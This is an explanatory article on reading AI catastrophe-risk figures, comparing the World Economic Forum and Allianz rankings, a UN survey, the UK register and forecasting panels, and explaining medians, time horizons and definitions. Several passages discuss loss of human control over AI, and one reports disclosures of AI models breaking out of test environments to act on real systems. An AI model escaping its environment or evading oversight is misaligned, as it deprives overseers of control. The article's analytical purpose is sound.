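# Comparing expert surveys, leaders' risk rankings and official risk matrices on AI catastrophe

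## The three kinds of risk judgement being compared

Governments, business organisations and researchers regularly publish judgements of how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, often alongside conventional hazards such as war, pandemics, extreme weather and financial crisis. Some of these judgements come from surveys of prominent people, some from surveys of specialists, and others from risk registers, the lists in which governments record the dangers they have assessed. AI's position varies widely among them.

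About 1,100 people from business, universities, government and civil society rated the severity of 33 risks for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, has 87 standalone risks, and an AI catastrophe is not one of them. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem that gradually weakens a country, and they assess it by a separate method, as the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage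 before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts but no special knowledge of AI, gave a 70% chance.

These results may not conflict, because 30th place, an absent entry and a 62% chance are answers to different questions. Anyone who has to act on such figures needs to know whether leaders, specialists and governments share one concern about AI and express it in different units, or are worried about different things. They also need to know whether the rankings are stable from one year to the next and from one group of respondents to another.

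### One hazard, judged three ways

Suppose that an old dam stands above a city, and that three bodies set out to judge the danger of its collapse.

For a specialist survey, a research institute asks people who study the hazard, in this case five dam engineers, how likely it is that the dam will collapse and kill at least 1,000 people before the end of 2036. It publishes their middle answer, 2%, as the probability of a defined event. The question specifies what has to happen, how much harm it has to do and by what date, so anyone will be able to check the outcome in 2037. One outcome reveals little about whether a 2% forecast was accurate, but researchers can score a long run of such forecasts. The question includes harm only as a threshold, so a flood that kills 1,001 people counts the same as one that kills 100,000.

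The chamber of commerce prefers a leaders' survey. Its 200 respondents run firms, councils and charities, and need not know anything about dams. They rate the severity of five local hazards from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The chamber ranks the hazards by average rating, and the dam comes third with 4.3. Because the survey doesn't ask for probability separately, respondents must each decide whether to account for it in their severity rating. Someone who thinks a collapse would be terrible but almost impossible could reasonably enter a 7 or a 2, and the average doesn't show which rule people followed. The Forum's survey was ambiguous in the same way, as it asked respondents for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk.

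The civil protection agency has to plan for the collapse, so its officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In theirs, the dam gives way at night with the reservoir full. They estimate the scenario's likelihood and the harm it would do, then enter it in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The UK government uses five bands of likelihood (below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%) and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. On that grid, a dam collapse with an estimated likelihood of 0.5% over five years and thousands of deaths would go in the second-lowest band for likelihood and the top level for impact.

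The same dam can have a 2% chance of a deadly collapse, rank third of five, and fall in a low-likelihood, catastrophic-impact cell without any of these judgements being wrong. Unlike the severity score, the cell separates likelihood from impact, but it is coarse, since a 6% risk and a 24% risk share a band. Its likelihood also applies only to the scenario the officials wrote, so a collapse in dry weather with the reservoir half empty would need a separate cell.

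### Likelihood, impact and time horizon

Likelihood is the chance that a stated event happens within a stated period. Impact is the harm the event would do if it happened. In ordinary speech, "a big risk" can mean either.

Researchers tend to reserve the word "catastrophic" for impact above some threshold, but their thresholds differ widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Its catastrophic level covered, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is over 800 million people at today's population.

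Experts' estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe, so a statement that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe means very little without the threshold attached. One panel's median probability was 62% for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The same panel's median for the far larger catastrophe by that date was 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The 272 experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, assuming nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. That figure is less startling given that a sufficiently expensive wave of cybercrime could meet the study's financial criterion without killing anyone.

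A judgement also needs a time horizon, which is the period it covers. A longer horizon can only raise the probability of an event or leave it unchanged, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the institute's median expert put the probability of the global catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A risk's rank, however, can rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. Between the Forum's two-year and ten-year lists, AI rose 25 places, while geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and tariffs) fell from 1st to 19th.

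Even a single risk matrix can use more than one time horizon. UK officials assess malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over the next two years because those threats change quickly, and all other risks over the next five.

### Mean and median

The five engineers' answers about the dam were 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 2%. The mean, the sum of the answers divided by their number, is 10%. The mean is five times the median because one very worried engineer answered 40%.

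Whether the median or the mean is better depends on the use. The median describes a typical respondent and is unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are. A small minority with an extreme view can shift the mean, which a planner might want if that minority could know something. The difference matters for AI because the Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means. If a few respondents in each group give very high answers, the two sets of percentages will differ even where the experts think alike.

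### Why a rank is relative

A year later the chamber of commerce repeats its survey, with these results:

| Hazard | Score, first year | Rank, first year | Score, second year | Rank, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 5.2 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 |
| River flood | 4.6 | 2 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Dam collapse | 4.3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Port closure | 4.0 | 4 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Wildfire | 3.9 | 5 | 4.9 | 2 |

The dam has dropped from third place to last, even though respondents' severity rating for its collapse rose from 4.3 to 4.5, because their worry about wildfire and the port grew faster.

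In real surveys too, a risk can fall in rank without being judged less severe. State-based armed conflict ranks 5th on the World Economic Forum's two-year list and 12th on its ten-year list. The Forum names geoeconomic confrontation as the only risk whose severity score respondents expected to improve between the two horizons, so armed conflict fell in rank because they expected other risks to worsen more. Sometimes a lower rank does reflect less worry. Every environmental risk scored lower on the two-year scale than it had the year before, and most also fell in rank. Readers need the scores to tell the two cases apart.

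Ranks also don't show how far apart the risks are. In the Delphi study, the five most severe AI risks scored 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44 on a five-point scale. Only 0.05 separates first from fifth, and a slightly different panel might well have ordered them differently. Equal scores don't imply equal probabilities either. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers or states both scored 3.49, but the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for races.

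### How AI might cause a catastrophe

A rank depends, finally, on how the makers of the list have divided up the subject, and AI is awkward to divide. Four routes to catastrophe come up again and again in the literature:

- People could misuse AI to develop biological or chemical weapons or to mount cyberattacks, two dangers that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, class as malicious use.
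- Humans could lose control of one or more AI systems, and find that winning it back was impossible or extremely costly.
- AI could fail by accident inside critical or military systems, and Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that critical failures of advanced models could disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks widely.
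- A person or small group in command of the most advanced AI could use it to dominate everyone else, a danger that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats as a catastrophe in its own right, because it could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also has four categories, but they are malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, so a race between companies or armies counts as a source of danger in itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which compares several such schemes, calls their coverage and categories fairly subjective. That seems right, because the categories can overlap. Saeri and colleagues, for example, concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their 24 headings.

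Specialists find some routes more believable than others. They disagree sharply about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters where an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would most likely come from, they most often pointed to AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and to cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The order could well be different for an event that killed a tenth of humanity.

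Two people can therefore both say that they fear AI and have different events in mind. The AI entry on the Forum's list or the UK register may also capture only part of the worry about AI, because other entries cover much of what AI might do. The Forum's 33 risks separately include cyber insecurity (6th over two years), armed conflict (5th), disruptions to critical infrastructure (22nd) and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (28th). The Forum interprets AI's 30th place to mean that respondents see its harms either as still distant or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. UK officials also track how AI changes risks already on the register, such as cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier for less skilled attackers to launch.

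## Reading risk rankings by business and policy leaders

AI's rank varies widely across surveys of leaders. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked it 30th of 33 risks over the next two years. In the *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026), an annual survey by the business insurer Allianz Commercial, it came second of 20. The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* ranks it 17th of 28, in an entry that also covers other new technologies. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security professionals for probabilities instead of ranking AI against other hazards. The median answer was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years.

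Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Some respondents voted, some gave ratings and some estimated probabilities. The periods covered ranged from one to 25 years, and "AI" included different harms in different surveys.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 people from business, universities, government and civil society, August–September 2025 | Voted for the likeliest crisis of 2026, then rated severity over two and ten years | 8th in the vote, 30th and 5th for severity, of 33 |
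| Allianz Commercial | 3,338 customers, brokers, insurance staff and others, October–November 2025 | Named up to three main business risks for the year ahead | 2nd of 20 |
| United Nations | 1,111 people from governments, civil society, business and universities, February–May 2024 | Rated likelihood and severity up to 2050 | 17th of 28 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security professionals, April–July 2026 | Estimated the probability of stated AI events | Median of 33% for loss of control within ten years |

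### The World Economic Forum's two rankings

The World Economic Forum recruits respondents from its own network of decision-makers and academics. It received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302. It excluded responses completed in under two minutes, those that gave only personal details, and apparent duplicates. Business accounted for 38% of the sample and universities for 24%, with most of the rest from civil society, governments and international organisations.

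Respondents first picked, from the list of 33 risks, the one they thought most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026. The Forum ranked the risks by number of votes. Geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18%, followed by armed conflict with 14%. AI came 8th with 4%, or about 52 people.

The question was only about relative likelihood. Someone who voted for AI might have put the chance of an AI crisis at 60% or at 6%, so long as nothing else on the list seemed more likely. Second choices weren't counted, so a respondent who thought a trade war slightly more likely than an AI crisis added nothing to AI's total. Risks outside the top few places received few votes, and the 23 below the top ten got 2% or less each. One percentage point is 13 people, so AI could have moved up or down a couple of places if about a dozen people had voted differently.

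For the second ranking, respondents rated every risk from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum told them to consider the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide, and it ranked the risks by average score. AI averaged 3.50 over two years, ranking 30th, and 5.28 over ten years, ranking 5th. Fewer people contributed to these averages than to the vote, as only 1,105 respondents rated any risk over either period, and the number who rated AI may be lower.

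The scores include no separate estimate of probability, and the Forum labelled only the two ends of the scale, so a 7 doesn't correspond to a stated number of deaths or dollars. An average of 5.28 therefore can't be converted into a probability, and 5th place doesn't show that leaders think an AI catastrophe is likely by 2036.

The Forum found that biodiversity loss worsened most in severity score, although AI rose the most places between the two lists. Biodiversity loss rose 24 places, from 26th to 2nd, and could have risen only one more.

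### What an average severity score leaves out

Suppose two groups of ten people each rate AI on the Forum's scale. Everyone in the first group is mildly concerned, while in the second, seven people see little to worry about and three fear a catastrophe.

| Rating | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

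Both groups would give AI the same score and, if they agreed about everything else, the same rank. But three people in group B, almost a third of the group, think AI is among the worst things that could happen, while nobody in group A does. A planner would want to ask those three people what they know, but couldn't tell from the average that they exist.

The same two groups would produce very different results if each member voted for only one risk. AI might get no votes from group A and three out of ten from group B, which might be enough to win on a list of 33 risks. A vote can show the concern of a minority that an average would dilute, but it leaves out everybody's second choice.

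The World Economic Forum published the distribution of ratings for AI. For the two-year outlook, the real respondents looked more like group A, as about seven in ten gave a 2, 3 or 4. Roughly one in twenty gave the maximum of 7. For the ten-year outlook, 28% gave a 7 and about half gave a 6 or a 7. AI's 5th place over ten years therefore reflects broad concern and not just a few alarmed people. Its 30th place over two years doesn't show that a small group expects AI to do the most severe kind of harm by 2028.

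Even the full spread of ratings also can't show how severe respondents expect the worst outcomes to be, because the scale stops at 7. A respondent who expects mass unemployment may enter a 7, and so may one who expects human extinction. The scale therefore groups together catastrophic outcomes that differ enormously in how many people they would kill.

### What the Forum's AI entry covers

Respondents rated "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the World Economic Forum defines as the negative consequences, intended or not, of advances in AI and related capabilities for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It's hard to think of an AI harm that this excludes. The definition also sets no minimum level of harm. For global risks in general, the Forum requires harm to "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources", but it doesn't say what proportion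 is significant.

The Forum's own chapter on AI shows how broad the entry is. It starts with jobs, citing a forecast that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. It also cites a much more optimistic forecast that 170 million jobs will be created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million lost. The Forum worries that productivity and unemployment could rise together, with the gains going mainly to highly skilled workers and owners of capital.

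The next group of harms is social. People whose jobs disappear may lose their sense of purpose, and people who rely on AI may lose skills. Convincing fakes could become so common that voters can't agree on basic facts, and a politician could dismiss any real scandal as fake. The chapter even includes air pollution from the manufacturing and electricity that AI needs, with an estimated public health cost in the United States of over $20 billion a year by 2028.

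The same part of the chapter discusses loss of control, which the Forum calls the "ultimate threat to societies". It describes a gradual process in which AI agents and robots take over more of the functions that people used to perform, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden leap in AI's abilities. If companies also use AI to develop better AI, they could stop understanding how their own systems work.

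The last group of risks is military. AI-powered weapons may misidentify a threat, or an enemy may corrupt their training data. In the Forum's most alarming example, an automated warning system misreads a missile test, a rival's AI system reacts to the defensive response, and a war begins before any leader has made a decision. The Forum adds that small groups might use AI to design biological weapons.

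Respondents had to put all of this into one number for each period, so someone thinking about office jobs and someone thinking about nuclear escalation rated the same entry. We can't tell which harms they had in mind, because the survey gave one broad definition and the chapter is the work of the Forum's staff and the experts they consulted. The 5th place ranking therefore can't support a claim that leaders fear loss of control or that they worry only about jobs.

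The AI entry also overlaps with the entries on jobs and false information. The Forum's definition of "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", which ranked 13th over two years, explicitly includes displacement by automation. False information ranked 2nd as a separate entry, so a respondent who was very worried about AI-generated fakes could have recorded that worry there, under AI, or under both.

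### Why AI came 30th

The Forum suggests that AI ranks low over two years either because its harms seem distant or because respondents count them under other risks. Both explanations are plausible, and the Forum's data give each some support.

The idea that AI's harms seem distant fits its much higher ten-year score. It also fits the answers when the Forum asked about the general outlook for technology as a whole. 32% of respondents expected a calm or stable two years, but only 18% expected a calm or stable decade. The idea fits less well with the vote on the likeliest crises of 2026. AI came 8th in that vote, one place above cyber insecurity, but finished 24 places below it on the two-year severity list. If AI's harms seemed too remote to matter by 2028, its high place in a vote about 2026 is odd. The most likely explanation is that the two results reflect different people. About 4% of respondents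 voted for AI, and a similar share gave it a 7 over two years. These may well be largely the same respondents, with the majority's low scores pulling the average down.

There is also some evidence that people connect AI with other entries. The World Economic Forum gave each respondent ten risks at random and asked which others each one would trigger. It mapped only the links that at least a quarter of respondents had named. Its map for AI shows links to 13 other risks, including false information, cyber insecurity, unemployment and inequality, but not armed conflict, which the Forum gives as an example. A link shows that people think one risk contributes to another, but not that they left the shared harm out when they scored AI.

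The Forum's separate Executive Opinion Survey gives a different impression of the same two years. Over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country. AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in 20. The two surveys differ in respondents, method and geographic scope, so their results don't contradict each other. But the second result is relevant to anyone who cites AI's 30th place in the main survey as proof that business leaders dismiss it as a short-term risk.

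Publicity can add to the confusion. In January, PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, carried a launch summary that said "AI anxiety soars" and, in the same sentence, that environmental risks had fallen in the short-term ranking. A reader could easily conclude that AI was near the top of the two-year list.

### AI as a risk to a business

The Allianz barometer ranks risks to companies, so AI's second place there does not directly contradict its 30th place in the Forum's list. Press coverage can easily make the two rankings sound contradictory, since both lists came out on 14 January 2026 and both concern "global" risks. In the barometer, "global" refers to where the respondents are.

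Allianz Commercial questioned 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories during October and November 2025. It calls them risk management experts, though they included the insurer's corporate customers, brokers and trade organisations, as well as underwriters, claims specialists, consultants and senior managers from Allianz itself. Each chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks they believed were most important. The limit of three applied per industry.

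AI's 32% therefore means that about a third of respondents put it among their top three risks. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, and business interruption third with 29%. The 32% is not directly comparable with the 4% who chose AI in the Forum's vote, because everyone there had a single choice. The barometer's percentages add up to about 274%, or 2.7 choices per person, so AI received about 12% of all choices. That is still three times its share in the Forum's vote, though Allianz's respondents were also choosing from a shorter list.

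The rest of the gap probably comes from what the entry covers. Allianz gives three examples: implementation challenges, liability exposures, and misinformation or disinformation. Allianz Commercial sorted respondents' concerns into three main kinds. Operational risks include failed systems and errors that spread through automated work. Legal risks include breaches of new rules and liability when AI's output harms somebody. Reputational risks include brand damage from biased decisions, data breaches or false information. The entry also covers the risk that a company spends heavily on AI but never gets beyond pilot projects.

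Managers can rank AI as a top risk without believing that it is dangerous to humanity, or even that it is bad for business. Allianz also asked 1,084 respondents how AI was affecting their industry, and 44% saw more benefits than risks, while 19% saw more risks than benefits. If a company is about to depend on AI, its managers can have good reason both to be enthusiastic about it and to name it as a top-three risk.

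Human health risk, for which Allianz's example is a pandemic outbreak, came 19th with 3%, a tenth of AI's share. Respondents almost certainly meant that their company was more likely to have trouble with AI than with a new disease in 2026, not that AI is ten times as dangerous to the world as a pandemic. Their answers are useful to an insurer or a company director, but close to irrelevant for somebody setting national priorities for catastrophic risk.

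AI's rise from 10th place a year earlier also needs careful reading, because the entry was then called "new technologies" and included AI only as an example.

### The United Nations' combined score

Of the three rankings, only the United Nations survey had separate questions on likelihood and severity. Its organisers received 1,786 responses between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. Risk specialists and academics made up 39% of the sample, civil society organisations 35%, and private companies less than 10%. The sample also included 83 official representatives of member states, with one response allowed per state.

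Respondents rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). They separately rated how severe the impact would be if the risk did occur by then, also from 1 to 7. This removes the main ambiguity in the Forum's question, because respondents didn't have to combine likelihood and severity into one number.

The UN then combined the two ratings into one "importance" score, which it describes as a compound of likelihood and severity, and ranked the risks by that score. The scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, which is too high for a sum of two seven-point ratings, so the UN presumably multiplied them. The maximum would then be 49. AI and frontier technology scored 31.0. A likelihood of 6.2 and a severity of 5 would give that score, but so would a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 6.2. Without the separate ratings, AI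 can't be placed on a risk matrix.

AI's rank of 17th also makes it look further from the top concerns than it is. The risks ranked 11th to 21st all scored between 30.2 and 32.3. AI scored 0.1 points below weapons of mass destruction and 1.1 points below a new pandemic. Climate change inaction ranked first, well ahead of this group, with a score of 37.2.

Respondents saw AI as a fairly near danger. When the UN asked when each risk would significantly harm a large part of humanity, 42% of those with an opinion on AI chose the next one to seven years, the highest share for any risk in that period. They also doubted that international institutions were ready. Each respondent rated, from 1 to 7, how able those institutions were to spot each of five randomly chosen risks early, make it less likely, and limit the damage. The UN averaged the three answers, and AI scored 4.1, slightly below the average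 of 4.3 for all risks. The main weakness was in spotting the risk early, where AI scored 4.2 against an average of 4.7. The UN therefore included AI among 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. AI made this shortlist for action despite ranking 17th for importance because the list also takes preparedness into account.

The UN's entry, like the Forum's, is broad. Its full name is "negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies", and the examples in its definition are inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. Loss of control isn't among them, although the definition doesn't exclude it. The concentration of power through technology, which some writers regard as a route to AI catastrophe, is a separate entry, ranked 19th. Cybersecurity breakdown and misinformation also have their own entries.

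The answers are more than two and a half years old, which is a long time for a judgement about AI. The UN promised to publish a second edition by December 2026. Until new results are available, 17th place is best treated as a record of opinion in early 2024.

### National security professionals and loss of control

Of these four surveys, the one by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues comes closest to asking directly about catastrophe. It is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and falls between a leaders' survey and a specialist survey. Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked or were working for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and more than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before a run of disclosures in late July and August about AI models that had broken out of their test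 environments and acted on real systems. Those incidents may have changed some respondents' minds.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and also hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. That support doesn't invalidate the answers, but people who agree to complete more than 70 questions about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and a sample of 111 can't represent the whole national security profession.

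The ranking comes from one question, which asked for the top threats that advanced AI poses to US national security. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three for 72% of respondents, automated disinformation for 51%, and security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI for 39% each. Every option was an AI threat, so the result doesn't show how respondents would rank AI against war or pandemics.

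On control, respondents estimated the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology adds on its web page that humans would have no way to regain control. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. Answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents at 15% or less and another quarter at 75% or more.

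The same web page then misreports the result, stating that 33% of respondents expected the scenario to occur. In the full report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. If a third of officials expected loss of control, we would not know how worried the other two thirds were. A median of 33% means that half of them put the chance at one in three or higher. Such mistakes are easy to make and repeat, so any striking percentage is worth checking against the original question.

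These respondents also distinguished loss of control from catastrophe. Asked separately about an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people, only 40% gave a probability of 5% or more, which puts the median below 5%. About one in four gave a probability of 10% or more. The typical estimate is far lower than for loss of control, even though the period is more than twice as long. Most respondents must therefore have imagined forms of lost control that don't kill people on that scale, or that do so only after 2050. Describing the 33% as the chance of an AI catastrophe would overstate the typical view more than sixfold.

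The researchers also asked how much risk of catastrophe respondents would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes this as their tolerance "for continuing to pursue global AI leadership". Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. In one passage, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents think the risk already exceeds what they would accept. The figure doesn't establish this, because it includes anyone whose estimate equals their limit, such as someone who would accept a 2% risk and estimates it at 2%.

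No respondent was highly confident that operators could detect an AI agent that had gone beyond its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour; 48% said that this depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

### A checklist for any such ranking

A reader should be able to answer four questions before relying on a leaders' ranking of AI or a news story about one. The answers are usually in the publisher's methods appendix.

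- Who answered? Look for the respondents' occupations, how the organisers found them, who paid, and how many people answered the particular question. A large sample of an organisation's customers or contacts is still not a sample of all leaders.
- What was the exact wording? Find out whether people voted, gave a rating or estimated a probability, and how many choices they had. Then read the definition of the AI entry, and see whether other entries on the list cover some of the same harms.
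- Harm to whom? A serious risk to a company's profits can be a minor one for a country, and a catastrophe for humanity may never appear on a list of business risks.
- Over what period? Quote the period together with the rank, and if the publisher gives more than one, quote them all.

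## Reading probabilities from AI specialists and forecasters

Some researchers ask for the probability of a precisely described event instead of asking people to rank or rate risks. Seven members of Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated how likely each of several hazards was to directly kill more than 1 million people in any one year of the next ten. Their question, like the one put to the dam engineers, specifies an event, a threshold of harm and a time frame. Forecasters who answer it differently therefore probably disagree about the hazard, whereas leaders who give AI different scores out of 7 may only disagree about what the scale means.

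Probabilities also carry more information than ranks, because sorting them into a ranking discards the numbers themselves. If a nuclear catastrophe has a 4% chance and an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, a government knows that the first is twice as likely. It can also multiply each probability by the harm expected if the catastrophe happens to judge how much a safeguard is worth.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls that the institute spent about six months on precise definitions for one project. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

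A tight definition can also exclude events readers care about. In June 2026 the institute published forecasts of when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Similarly, a permanent loss of human control over AI in which few people died wouldn't count as a catastrophe under a definition based on deaths.

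### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Those forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to collect monthly predictions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. "AI expert" is a loose label here, since more than half of these experts were economists or policy specialists.

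The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US general public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were mainly about geopolitics, and most had answers within a year or two.

Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys and explained their answers in writing. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professional groups, and few of those were statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. The large disagreements were between individuals. Where experts could give a range, about half of the total variation came from their disagreement with one another and half from each person's own uncertainty.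 Because the answers vary widely, a median from this panel doesn't represent a consensus.

### What the panel forecast in Wave 9

The panel's Wave 9 survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

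| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | About 67% |

The median forecast is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists gave the same main reason, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into action.

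To estimate AI's share of the risk, the institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert put the probability of one by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute then divided each expert's AI figure by their figure for all causes and took the median of the results. This share depends on what people count as an AI catastrophe. If AI helped to start a nuclear war, for example, one expert might attribute the catastrophe to AI and another to nuclear weapons. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right.

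For the much smaller AI-caused event (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050), the median probability was 35% among the general public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031.

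The superforecasters' higher figure shows that they do not always worry less than other groups. The general public's lower figure does not show that ordinary people would give a lower probability of a global catastrophe, because the events are so different. The institute's headline results for the 10% threshold come only from the experts.

Other answers also depended on the pace of progress. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if progress is rapid. The panel also put the chance that a major government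 restricts an AI release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

### Why the scenarios don't give one overall probability

It is tempting to quote 10% as the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe this century. But the 10% applies only if progress is rapid, just as the 2% applies only if it is slow. An overall probability would have to weight every scenario by how likely it is:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

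Murphy and colleagues provide rough weights. In the panel's 2025 surveys, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% probability and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. The headline results of Wave 9 don't include a catastrophe forecast for moderate progress, but it presumably falls between 2% and 10%. With those numbers, the overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 would be between about 4% and 8%.

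That range is an illustration and shouldn't be quoted as the panel's view. The weights are a year old and came from a question about how panel members would describe the world in 2030. Medians from separate questions also can't simply be multiplied and added. Experts who think rapid progress is likely may also be the ones who think it is especially dangerous, and to allow for that, the institute would have to do the calculation for each expert before taking the median.

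Speed may not explain the whole gap between 2% and 10% either. An expert who imagines human-level AI by 2030 may also imagine an arms race or weak regulation, and raise the forecast for those reasons. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress. A policy that slowed AI but left an arms race in place might reduce the risk by less than the gap suggests.

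### The 2008 Oxford survey

Researchers were putting AI beside other hazards long before this panel existed. In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers at three levels of harm. These are the results for AI and the main conventional hazards:

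| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

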